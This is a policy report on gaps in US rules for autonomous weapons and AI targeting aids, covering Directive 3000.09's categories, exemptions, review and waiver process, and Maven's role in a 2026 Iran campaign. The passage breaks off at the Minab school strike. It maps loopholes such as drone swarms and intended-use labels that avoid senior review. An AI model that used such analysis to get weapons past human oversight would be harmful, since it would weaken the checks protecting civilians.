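# Gaps in military policy for autonomous decision systems, and how to find them before deployment

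## Military directives, doctrine and rules of engagement, and what counts as a gap in them

Military policy on autonomous systems is the body of law, orders and manuals that governs when an armed force may build and use machines that find targets, recommend actions or fire with little or no human involvement. No country had a formal policy on autonomy in weapons until November 2012, when the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, but such weapons had existed for decades. The US Navy has used the Phalanx, a gun that can engage incoming missiles by itself, since 1980 (Horowitz, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then attacks it, dates from the early 1990s (Just Security, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, 2026).

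The department reissued the directive in January 2023. In June 2026 the White House, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, because AI is changing so quickly. The update was still pending in late July. Doctrine, rules of engagement and operating concepts have had less attention, and most still assume that a person makes each decision to use force. Where a machine now makes or shapes that decision, a commander may find no rule that applies, or two that conflict.

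### From the law of war down to the unit

The crew of a ship's gun, like the users of any weapon, works under several layers of documents, which differ in who writes them and how binding they are.

| Document | Who issues it | Does it bind? | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of war | States, through treaties and custom | Yes, on states and individuals | What may anyone lawfully attack, and by what means? |
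| National statutes and directives | Legislatures; defence ministries | Yes, within the state or the ministry | Which systems may the force build and field, and who must approve them? |
| Doctrine | The armed services and joint staffs | It guides; commanders keep discretion | How does the force normally conduct this kind of operation? |
| Rules of engagement | Political leaders and commanders | Yes, as orders | When, where, against whom and how may this force use force? |
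| Concept of operations | The service or command that will use the system | Only where an order or an approval makes it a condition | Who will use the system, for what, where and under what conditions? |
| Unit procedures | Units and their parent services | Standing procedures usually do; tactics and techniques advise | What does the crew do, step by step, including when something fails? |

The United Nations Charter, the Geneva Conventions and the rest of international law form the top layer of rules. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and take precautions. *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025) groups most of the remaining layers under the name "tactical governance", meaning the internal tools a defence establishment uses to turn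 broad obligations into practice. Persi Paoli and Afina, who work at the UN's disarmament research institute, chose the subject partly because new treaties are hard to negotiate at present, while armed forces can rewrite their own procedures at any time.

National rules come in layers too. Congress can legislate on top of a directive, and AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* deals with notification when the Department of Defense waives Directive 3000.09. *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), approved by the deputy secretary of defense, applies to every part of the department and covers how it designs, tests, approves and uses weapons with autonomous functions. For conduct in the field, the directive mostly relies on other rules, requiring whoever authorises or operates such a weapon to follow the law of war, treaties, safety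 rules and the applicable rules of engagement.

Doctrine is less strict, and gives a force a common language and a record of what has worked. The US Army's targeting manual, FM 3-60, treats targeting as a command process in which, as Global Security Review summarises it, commanders remain the final approval authority. Rules of engagement are orders, and can specify the boundaries of an area or the standard of identification a crew must reach before firing. Some rules are permanent and others change with the operation. A fixed hierarchy determines who may request a change and who may grant it.

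Unit procedures contain the detail. Persi Paoli and Afina cite several armies' drone procedures, which give steps for handing over control, responding to a lost signal and landing in an emergency. They suggest that similar procedures for AI systems should state who may approve activation and how an operator overrides the machine.

Higher-level military policy delegates detailed rules to lower levels. Directive 3000.09 instructs the military services to write the employment concepts, doctrine, tactics and training that will let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard it does not define. It contains no procedures for any particular weapon. Delegating is sensible in a large organisation, since nobody in Washington can write the drill for every weapon. But a reader can find a clause on almost any subject in the higher-level documents and still not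 know what a crew should do, because the clause is an instruction to somebody else to write the rule. Someone therefore has to check whether the rule has been written.

### The loop, and the line between a weapon and a decision aid

Writers usually sort these systems by a person's role in the "loop" of finding a target, deciding and acting. With a person *in* the loop, the machine needs human approval for each action. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a 2012 definition from the advocacy group Human Rights Watch under which such robots can deliver force "only with a human command". A person *on* the loop supervises and can stop the machine, which otherwise goes ahead. A person *out* of the loop does neither once the system is active.

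The Pentagon uses different categories. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, which roughly matches "in the loop". An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention. This second category includes even weapons with a person on the loop, meaning a supervisor who can shut the weapon off.

The labels also depend on how a machine is used. An operator normally controls the Phalanx gun directly, but can change their place in the loop by switching it to an automatic mode when more missiles are coming in than a person can track. According to Just Security, the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop". But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each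 engagement. If so, procedure and design choices keep the Altius semi-autonomous, and another force could make different choices with much the same aircraft.

Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023, would drop the loop terms. His example is a future air-to-air missile fired where radio links do not work. A commander has authorised the use of force and a pilot has launched the missile, which then looks for its target with a computer-vision algorithm and cannot be called back. A human is in the loop for the operation as a whole, but not for the last seconds of flight. Even careful writers mix up the terms. Persi Paoli and Afina describe a rule that a human must confirm every lethal engagement as either "on" or "in" the loop, when by the usual definitions it can only be "in". Horowitz is right that the phrase makes a poor legal standard, but it is still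 useful for describing one mode of one system at one moment, as long as the speaker names the mode. The US government still uses the phrase for nuclear weapons. In its 2022 policy review, it promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them.

Policy also distinguishes weapons from decision aids, which are software that detects, ranks or recommends targets or actions but does not itself release a weapon. The same software can be part of either, depending on what it is connected to. Image-recognition software that steers a missile onto a truck is part of a weapon system, but if it only draws a box around the truck on an analyst's screen, it is a decision aid. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to systems that are not weapon systems, so the software on the analyst's screen can fall outside it, even though the truck may be destroyed in both cases.

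### What a policy gap is

This report defines a policy gap narrowly, as a question about a system's use that an armed force must answer before fielding the system and that no binding rule currently in effect resolves clearly and in practice.

*Before fielding* excludes the many matters that a commander can settle on the day. *Binding* excludes doctrine and speeches. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators, as CNN reported, that "humans make decisions" and AI does not make lethal ones, he was describing practice as he saw it, and a battery commander cannot use that statement as an instruction. *In force* excludes drafts. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved text in 2026 that would create a repository for system failures and near misses, but committee text is not binding until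 it becomes law. *Clearly* and *in practice* matter most, because a force can have a rule on paper and still have a gap.

These gaps come in six kinds. The plainest is silence, where the documents do not address the question. Directive 3000.09 requires an extra high-level approval, the senior review, for some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It also calls for a written record whenever the department determines that a weapon does not need this review. But the paragraph that calls for the record does not name the official who makes that determination, and soon after the directive came out, Human Rights Watch (2023) asked for clarity about which person or agency does.

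An exclusion from scope can look similar, but in this case the drafters considered the subject and chose to leave it out. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. An exclusion is a gap only if no other policy covers the subject. Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023) that several other policies already govern cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive. Coverage is less certain for AI outside weapons. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June 2026 that the directive does not cover the use of newer AI technology or specific testing protocols for it. That slightly overstates the gap for AI inside weapons, since the directive orders the Pentagon's chief AI officer to issue testing guidance for it. The description is fair for a program that drafts target lists, and the next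 step would be to find out whether another document covers such programs.

The directive lets the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, instead of an individual target, but the phrase is vague. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted by a reconnaissance aircraft 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive clearly applies, but it does not settle whether the swarm may hunt the tanks one by one. If the swarm may do so, the drones are deciding which tanks belonged to the formation, and the operator has less say in which tanks are attacked.

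Documents can also conflict. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, compares two British texts. The defence ministry's rulebook on AI, Joint Service Publication 936, calls for "appropriate human oversight", while its policy paper *Ambitious, safe, responsible* uses the phrase "meaningful human control", to be achieved through human involvement suited to the context. Two texts conflict only if some system could satisfy one and fail the other, and that might be true here. US officials have consistently rejected "meaningful human control" because, as Horowitz explains, they take it to imply closer supervision than many existing guided weapons receive. An officer who interprets the phrase as they do will approve fewer systems than one who applies only the oversight standard.

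Some rules fail because they assume circumstances that have changed. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that in 2022 the original directive still required a signature from the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, a post that no longer existed. The 2023 text fixed that by dividing the job between two successors. The definitions also assume that autonomy is located in the weapon, which is harder to fix. AI agents (programs that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal) may operate in planning software, long before anyone aims a weapon, and it is not clear where they fall in the Pentagon's categories.

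The last kind of gap is an existing rule that people do not apply. In October 2026 a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). This kind of gap is hard to establish. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 finding by Congress's research service that no weapon was known to have gone through senior review. That could mean that programs were avoiding the review, or equally that nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, which is how CSIS read the record in 2022. When civil society groups asked a Pentagon official about it in January 2023, the official declined to discuss individual systems.

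Different kinds of gap need different remedies. A policy that doesn't address an issue needs a new clause, but a rule that programs already ignore needs inspectors or a commander who refuses to sign off. Fixing a gap can also turn it into another kind. In 2022 it was unclear whether retraining a weapon's machine-learning model on new data required another senior review. The 2023 text requires a new review when a modified weapon's algorithms, missions, environments or targets "substantially differ" from those in the approved version, enough that the original approval no longer covers the weapon. This answers the question in principle, but program offices can still disagree about what "substantially" means.

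### Permissions and missing equipment

In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements at the Pentagon's joint office for countering small drones, said that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop" and that department policy required a human to authorise the engagement at some point. Two months later General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, described a similar limit on lethal force against people and thought it was well within current policy. Both were mistaken about what the policy required, as CSIS, which collected the two statements, noted that no such requirement appears in Directive 3000.09 or any other department policy. Pelini's mistake is the odder one, because defending bases against drones is among the uses that the directive allows and can exempt from senior review.

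Horowitz writes that his office deliberately left a human-in-the-loop rule out of the directive, which instead requires human judgment over the use of force, and that a commander can exercise this judgment before launch. A deliberate permission is not a gap, because the question has been decided. Disagreeing with the policy is legitimate, but it requires different arguments from those that show a gap.

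The officers' mistake can still do harm. If a colonel in charge of requirements believes in a prohibition that does not exist, his office is not applying the actual policy. The permission itself is not a gap, but a widespread misreading of it comes close to the sixth kind of gap, a rule that people do not apply.

The word "gap" also causes confusion. In defence planning it usually means a capability gap, something a force cannot do because it lacks the equipment or the people. The White House memorandum of June 2026 covers both capability and policy. One section orders faster procurement to close the "capability gap" between the AI models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Another orders the rewriting of Directive 3000.09, which is a matter of policy. Buying equipment does not supply a missing rule, and it often reveals that one is missing. A base that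 cannot stop a drone swarm has a capability gap. Once it buys a gun that can, someone has to decide who may switch the gun to automatic, and if no order covers that decision, the base has a policy gap.

### Does the law of war already cover it?

Many military lawyers and officials would say that the search for gaps rests on a false premise, because the law of war applies to every use of force, whatever the weapon. A commander who sends an autonomous drone against a village is as responsible for the attack as he would be for an artillery barrage. Horowitz says the directive mostly restates requirements that every weapon must already meet, and a weapon that its users could not employ lawfully would fail legal review anyway. Persi Paoli and Afina, who take the risks of military AI seriously, make a related point about responsibility. Armed forces already have strict procedures for requesting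 and delegating authority to release weapons, so a clause on AI might clarify matters, but "the architecture to avoid an accountability gap is already in place".

A policy gap concerns what people should do before something goes wrong, whereas an accountability gap would leave nobody responsible afterward. For example, the law forbids the crew of a warship with an automatic defensive gun to attack an airliner, and requires them to take precautions. It does not specify whether the captain or the watch officer may turn on the automatic mode, what radar evidence justifies doing so, or who turns it off when the ship's own helicopter comes back. Similarly, CNN reported that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but places no other explicit limits on where AI may be used between finding a target and striking it, and that legal experts see new questions about when and how often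 a human must be involved.

Supporters of the existing framework partly concede this in their recommendations. Persi Paoli and Afina see an urgent need to translate existing legal obligations into operational guidance, and they want rules of engagement that can confine an AI weapon to a set area or make it check in with a human after a set time. Such rules would be unnecessary if the law alone supplied those limits.

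But the objection is right that autonomous weapons do not operate in a legal vacuum, and that armed forces deliberately leave many decisions to commanders because a rule written in an office may fit the battlefield badly. Anyone who alleges a gap therefore has to name the unanswered question and show why leaving it to the commander's judgment on the day would be too late.

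## Which systems the US directive on autonomous weapons covers

Finding questions that Directive 3000.09 leaves unanswered requires first knowing which systems it governs, and that can depend on a single word. As far as public reports show, the January 2023 version is still current. The White House order of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update the directive, but no report of a new version had appeared by early December.

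### Who selects the target

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. Selection means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. Once activated, an autonomous weapon "can select and engage targets" by itself, while a semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. Operator-supervised weapons count as autonomous, but they are designed to let a person end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon malfunctions.

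The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what its owners intend it to do, so some weapons meet both definitions. Anduril's Altius drone is probably one of them, based on Just Security's description. Intended use determines whether such a weapon needs senior review, because a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". Under that wording, a force could buy a drone that can select and attack targets by itself, plan never to use that ability, and skip the review.

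The semi-autonomous class is broad. A weapon in it may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to the target. It may also lock on after launch if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on. War on the Rocks compares the class to today's precision-guided weapons.

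Even specialists mix up the categories. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) contrasts supervised weapons with autonomous ones, though the directive counts supervised weapons as autonomous. The primer also describes senior review as required for some semi-autonomous weapons. That was possible under the directive's 2012 text, but since 2023 only weapons with an autonomous mode have needed the review.

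### Exclusions and exemptions

The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand (with a laser or a wire, for example), mines, unexploded ordnance, or systems that are not weapon systems. The exclusion for non-weapons dates from 2023 and is not in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012).

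Other weapons are covered but exempt from senior review. They still have to meet the directive's requirements on testing, training and legal review. There are four exempt classes:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard, against equipment ("materiel targets") in attacks that come very fast or in overwhelming numbers
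- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles against materiel targets
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets, such as some kinds of electronic attack

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was also new in 2023. The 2012 text exempted automatic defences only at manned sites and on manned platforms, and it ruled out "selecting humans as targets". The current text relies mainly on the phrase "materiel targets" to exclude people. Neither wording makes clear whether a system may target an attacking speedboat under the exemption, since the boat is equipment with people in it.

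### Five systems, clause by clause

| System | Result under the 2023 text | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition that picks its target after launch | Covered; needs senior review | "select" |
| Ship's automatic defence gun | Covered; exempt from senior review | "local defense", "materiel targets" |
| Target-nominating software | Outside, unless it is part of a weapon system | "not weapon systems" |
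| Unarmed drone that assigns targets to armed ones | The unarmed drone is outside; the text is unclear about the group | "unarmed", "operator" |
| Offensive cyber tool | Outside | "cyberspace" |

Suppose a loitering munition is launched with a search area and a description of what to attack. The directive expressly covers guided munitions "capable of automated target selection". This one is autonomous because it selects its target after activation, and none of the exemptions fits this kind of attack, so it needs senior review before development and again before fielding. A program office could not avoid review by calling the description a "specific target group", which would make the weapon semi-autonomous, because under the glossary neither a general class of targets nor a particular model of tank counts as a specific group. A US weapon that worked like the Israeli Harpy, attacking whatever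 enemy radar it detected, would therefore be autonomous.

But a weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator picks the target first. This includes earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition from the US company AeroVironment, which could keep chasing a selected target after losing the data link, according to Just Security. The hardware alone may not determine how a weapon is classified, as a dispute over the Turkish Kargu-2 drone shows. A 2021 UN report described its use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous. Its maker, STM, disputed this. To classify the drone under the directive, an official would need to know what the operators had selected before they lost contact.

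The 2012 text required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that a drone that lost contact would not start selecting new targets. The 2023 text has no equivalent clause. A drone designed to select targets on its own after losing contact would still need senior review, because that mode is autonomous. But only the general requirements to minimise failures and to stop or ask for input now cover accidental target selection.

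The ship's gun is clearly autonomous when its crew switches it to automatic. It is exempt because someone supervises it, it shoots at missiles and drones, and it defends a ship with people aboard. It loses the exemption if nobody is in a position to stop it, because it is then no longer operator-supervised, or if the crew turns it on a shore position, because that is not local defence. In either case the regional commander needs specific approval first. Moving the gun to an uncrewed ship would have ended the exemption under the 2012 text, but not under the 2023 text.

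Target-nominating software searches sensor and intelligence data and gives an officer a ranked list of possible targets. If the officer then sends the chosen targets to a separate artillery unit, the software is probably not a weapon system, so the directive would not cover it. This is uncertain because the directive does not define "weapon system" and refers readers to the Pentagon's general dictionary of military terms. It also lists pointing out and ranking targets among the things a semi-autonomous weapon may do. Target-nominating software is therefore covered when it runs inside a missile battery's fire-control computer, but the same software on a headquarters server may not be. If engineers connect that server directly to the launchers and nobody approves the targets, the combination is an autonomous weapon and needs senior review.

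The directive has a gap for groups of drones in which one selects the targets and others attack them. An unarmed drone might fly ahead of several armed drones, find vehicles and assign one to each of them to attack. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, even autonomous ones, so it does not cover the scout by itself. The armed drones engage targets but do not select them, so individually they are not autonomous. They are not semi-autonomous either, because an operator must select a semi-autonomous weapon's targets, and the glossary defines an operator as "a person". On this reading, the group could find and attack vehicles with no human involvement after launch and meet neither definition, although a single drone that did the same job would need approval from four senior officials.

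It makes more sense to read the directive as treating the scout and the armed drones as one weapon system, since together they select and engage targets without an operator. But the directive doesn't specify where one system ends and another begins. If one program office buys the scout and another buys the armed drones, each may believe it has no autonomous weapon to submit.

The cyber tool is the easiest of the five to classify. The directive covers non-kinetic force in general, but it excludes "cyberspace capabilities" by name and makes no exception for tools that cause physical damage. According to Horowitz, other policies govern cyber tools. The directive does cover an autonomous radio jammer, but exempts it from senior review as long as it uses non-lethal force against equipment.

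### Who signs, and who can waive the review

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a non-exempt autonomous weapon before it enters formal development. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering as an approver. Fielding means making a weapon available for operations rather than for tests, exercises or experiments, and it includes sending a prototype on operations.

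At the development stage, the officials review designs and plans. They verify, among other things, that the design lets people exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, that the weapon will stop or ask for input if it cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. At the fielding stage, they verify that tests have shown technicians can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, that someone is monitoring for changes in its environment, data and use that could cause failures, and that the legal review is complete. A working group drawn from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices and the Joint Staff supports the officials. It will also advise a service on whether a weapon needs senior review, though the directive does not require the service to ask.

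In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. Under the 2012 text, a waiver could not remove the legal review, but the 2023 text omits that protection. The omission probably has limited effect, because a waiver covers only the senior review's requirements, and a separate paragraph obliges the services to conduct a legal review of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they buy or modify. The testing rules also still apply. In its defence act for fiscal 2026, the U.S. Congress required the secretary to report each waiver within 30 days, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration.

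### How often anyone has used the review

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet been "required to undergo the Senior Review". Three years later, Horowitz confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the department had triggered the full process. DefenseScoop (2023) reported a remark from August 2023 that the process had started. But when the outlet asked for details that September, a spokesperson said the department could not comment on reviews of "any particular weapon system".

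The U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* requires the secretary of defense to report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the reports must list the weapons approved, those under review, those not approved after a review, and any waivers with their dates. The reports must be unclassified but may have a classified annex, so Congress may know much more than the public does. The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that senior officials had still not confirmed whether the United States was developing such weapons or already had them, and in June DefenseScoop (2026) described the Pentagon as largely unforthcoming about its reviews.

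The exemptions help explain the lack of reviews through 2022. They cover nearly all guided missiles and automatic guns that defend ships, which leaves mainly offensive weapons that pick their own targets subject to review. The lack of information since 2023 is harder to interpret because it is consistent with several approvals or with none.

Human Rights Watch considers the directive too permissive. In February 2023 it argued that the new text kept "significant loopholes" from the old one, including the waiver. Horowitz had already told reporters, according to Breaking Defense (2023), that the revision was "not a major policy change" and that the directive sets requirements but prohibits no particular weapon. CSIS had made much the same case in 2022, describing a policy that requires a rigorous review of any autonomous weapon that is not exempt. Outside experts who spoke to Breaking Defense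 (2023) after the reissue thought that the new flowchart and working group had finally made it possible for a program to complete the review, without adding major new limits.

Much of this disagreement is about the directive's purpose. Human Rights Watch wants limits on autonomous weapons, and a procedure that can end in approval is a weak limit. Horowitz and CSIS defend the procedure. But Human Rights Watch has a good point about the waiver even if one accepts the view of Horowitz and CSIS. If the review is what makes it acceptable to permit these weapons, an undefined power to skip it is a serious weakness. The department is most likely to use that power in wartime, when it has the least time to find a weapon's faults.

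### The order to rewrite it

The White House memorandum, NSPM-11, gives little guidance on what the new text should contain. It orders the secretary to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and to follow the memorandum's general policy. That policy includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also making AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Taken literally, that definition could be stricter than the 2023 directive, which allows a missile that nobody can recall after launch. The memorandum also orders a separate policy on AI in national security systems generally, which might cover the software that nominates targets, which the directive leaves out.

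A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, sent Defense Secretary Hegseth six questions and gave him two weeks to answer. Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and what protected civilians in countries that host US forces. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed the risk that an adversary would use an incident to get those forces restricted or expelled, and how it was balancing speed against deliberate manipulation of the weapons. He also asked whether allies had received briefings about autonomous weapons on their territory, and who was working on civilian harm. His friendly-fire question also covers recommendations from decision-support software, which the 2023 text mostly excludes. When NOTUS spoke to him the following week, he had not received a reply.

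A Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not require this, as CSIS had pointed out four years earlier when officers made the same mistake. If the department misdescribes its current policy, it may have trouble explaining what a revision changes.

The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said this would be a "big change". The Arms Control Association described the House bill as less specific than the Senate's and more deferential to the Pentagon.

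Analysts disagree about how much the definitions should change. Noah Tan, writing in Just Security in July 2026, would keep them but set tighter bounds on "specific target group" and clarify where AI agents belong. The directive already covers part of his concern. Its glossary expressly excludes general classes, while Tan only infers from the repeated use of "particular" that "any armored vehicle" might be too broad a target group. The directive does not resolve his case of a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. He also suggests that the directive is naturally read to mean that the US military does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons. The text does not support that reading, because it permits such weapons after two rounds of approval. It is not publicly known whether anyone has given those approvals.

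In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande would change more, defining an autonomous weapon as any "agent", in a munition or in the software commanding it, that can select and engage targets without a human. They argue that officials still look for autonomy in the drone or missile, while the important decisions are moving into software that combines sensor data and directs many drones at once. Ukraine, which fields about 400 types of drone, already relies on a system called Delta to coordinate them, although people still make the engagement decisions.

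Their definition would close the gap shown by the unarmed drone, because the software that assigns the targets and directs the attack would itself be the weapon. The directive would still not cover software that nominates targets, as long as a person approved each one. But they also write that the directive would then cover any military agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction". This much broader test would include the nominating software, many cyber tools, and perhaps a program that schedules fuel for bombers. The narrower definition would be the better amendment, since an official could apply it without tracing every contribution to an attack.

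When the Pentagon updates the directive, the defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary to explain the changes to the defence committees within 30 days. Meanwhile, the department is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command that will need the rules. Hegseth announced the plans on September 30, 2026, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the command is meant to begin operating in October 2027. The Pentagon wants it to have "service-like authorities", including powers to acquire weapons.

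The 2023 directive would bind the new command, as it binds every part of the department, but it assigns the duty to submit weapons for senior review only to the military departments, Special Operations Command, and the defence agencies and field activities. A new combatant command that bought its own drones would not be on that list. Unless the update adds the command, its weapons would need approval, but the directive would not require anyone in the command to request it.

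## Decision aids that shape or make targeting choices

Directive 3000.09 mostly does not cover software that nominates targets, as long as a person approves each one. US forces now rely heavily on such software. The data company Palantir builds their main program, the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a 2017 Pentagon AI project. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a senior Pentagon official who said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September.

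### From detection to strike

An attack goes through roughly seven steps. A person or machine detects an object, identifies it, ranks it against other targets and matches a weapon to it. A person then approves the strike, a unit carries it out, and the staff assess the result. Maven supports nearly all of these steps in one program. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models find possible targets in satellite or drone video and put a yellow box around each. A user can pick one, see which aircraft or launchers are near it, compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch its effects. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between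 them by hand.

| Step | What software can do | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Search sensor data for objects of interest | Which objects a person never sees |
| Identify | Label an object, or carry over a label from a database | Whether a building appears as a base or a school |
| Rank | Put candidates in order of importance | Which targets get attention, and when |
| Match a weapon | Propose and rank aircraft, missiles or guns | How soon the strike comes and how destructive it is |
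| Approve | Present the case for the strike | Which evidence the approver has in front of them |
| Strike | Pass the order to the unit | Little by this point |
| Assess | Show imagery of the result | Whether anyone orders a second strike |

Identification is the hardest of these steps for an approving officer to check. The officer can look at a truck that the software has drawn a box around, but if the screen shows a building labeled "naval facility", the officer cannot tell from the label who wrote it or when. Ranking has a similar weakness, since an officer can strike a bad target off the list but cannot easily notice that a better one is missing.

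Analysts can also question Maven in ordinary language through large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A former technology chief for the program said that the models can find patterns across thousands of detections and help develop courses of action. An unnamed official credited them with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The model in Maven was Anthropic's Claude until at least the spring of 2026, by which time the company was in a dispute with the Pentagon over the terms of Claude's use.

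### When a click counts as selection

An officer who clicks on a yellow box and orders a strike has selected a target in the directive's sense, so the missile counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. The classification doesn't depend on how the officer came to choose that box.

Suppose software examines 10,000 buildings and shows an officer a ranked list of 200, of which the officer approves 195. The software has ruled out 9,800 buildings and the officer five. In the directive's terms, the officer selected all 195 targets. That may be a fair description if the officer compared each building with recent imagery and the software's list was good. But if the officer only glanced at the labels, the software in effect made the selection, even though the officer formally complied with the rule. The record of approvals would look the same in both cases. To distinguish them, an inspector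 would need to know what the officer looked at and for how long, and whether the officer would have caught a mistake. The inspector could test the last of these by planting known errors in the list during an exercise and counting how many the officer approves.

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that decision aids have escaped scrutiny because of a flawed presumption about the human's role, and that these aids can introduce errors, bias and risks of escalation. The presumption is sound when an officer is careful, but a rule about who selected the target does not distinguish careful officers from careless ones.

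### The 2026 campaign against Iran

Israel put target-generating software into use in 2023 and 2024. The Belfer Center at Harvard lists Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems among the AI tools that armed forces have already deployed. The American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on February 28, 2026, and was on a larger scale. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. By Stanley's count, they hit 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

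Accounts of what the software did in those first hours differ. According to The Decoder, The Washington Post reported that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Guardian added that Maven recommended weapons based on stockpiles and past performance against similar targets, and used automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. A later article in The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets and instead works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

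The claim about 1,000 targets is probably an overstatement. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes former officers who said that Central Command keeps a target list the United States has compiled over decades. They said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites already on the list. Many of the sites that US forces hit on the first day had therefore probably been on file for years, and the software's larger contribution may have been to rank them and match them with weapons. That would still give the software considerable influence, because a site that has been in the database since 2013 becomes a target when it moves to the top of the list.

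*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, as writing during the campaign that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Nothing in the reporting contradicts him, but his assurance covers only the approval step and leaves open how much had already been decided in earlier steps.

There is less evidence on whether Maven makes targeting more accurate. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives measurements only of speed and staffing. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Harm rose in the period when the US military introduced Maven, but this does not show that the software caused the rise.

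### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh, a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian officials gave higher figures. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late October, so what is known of its findings comes from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters.

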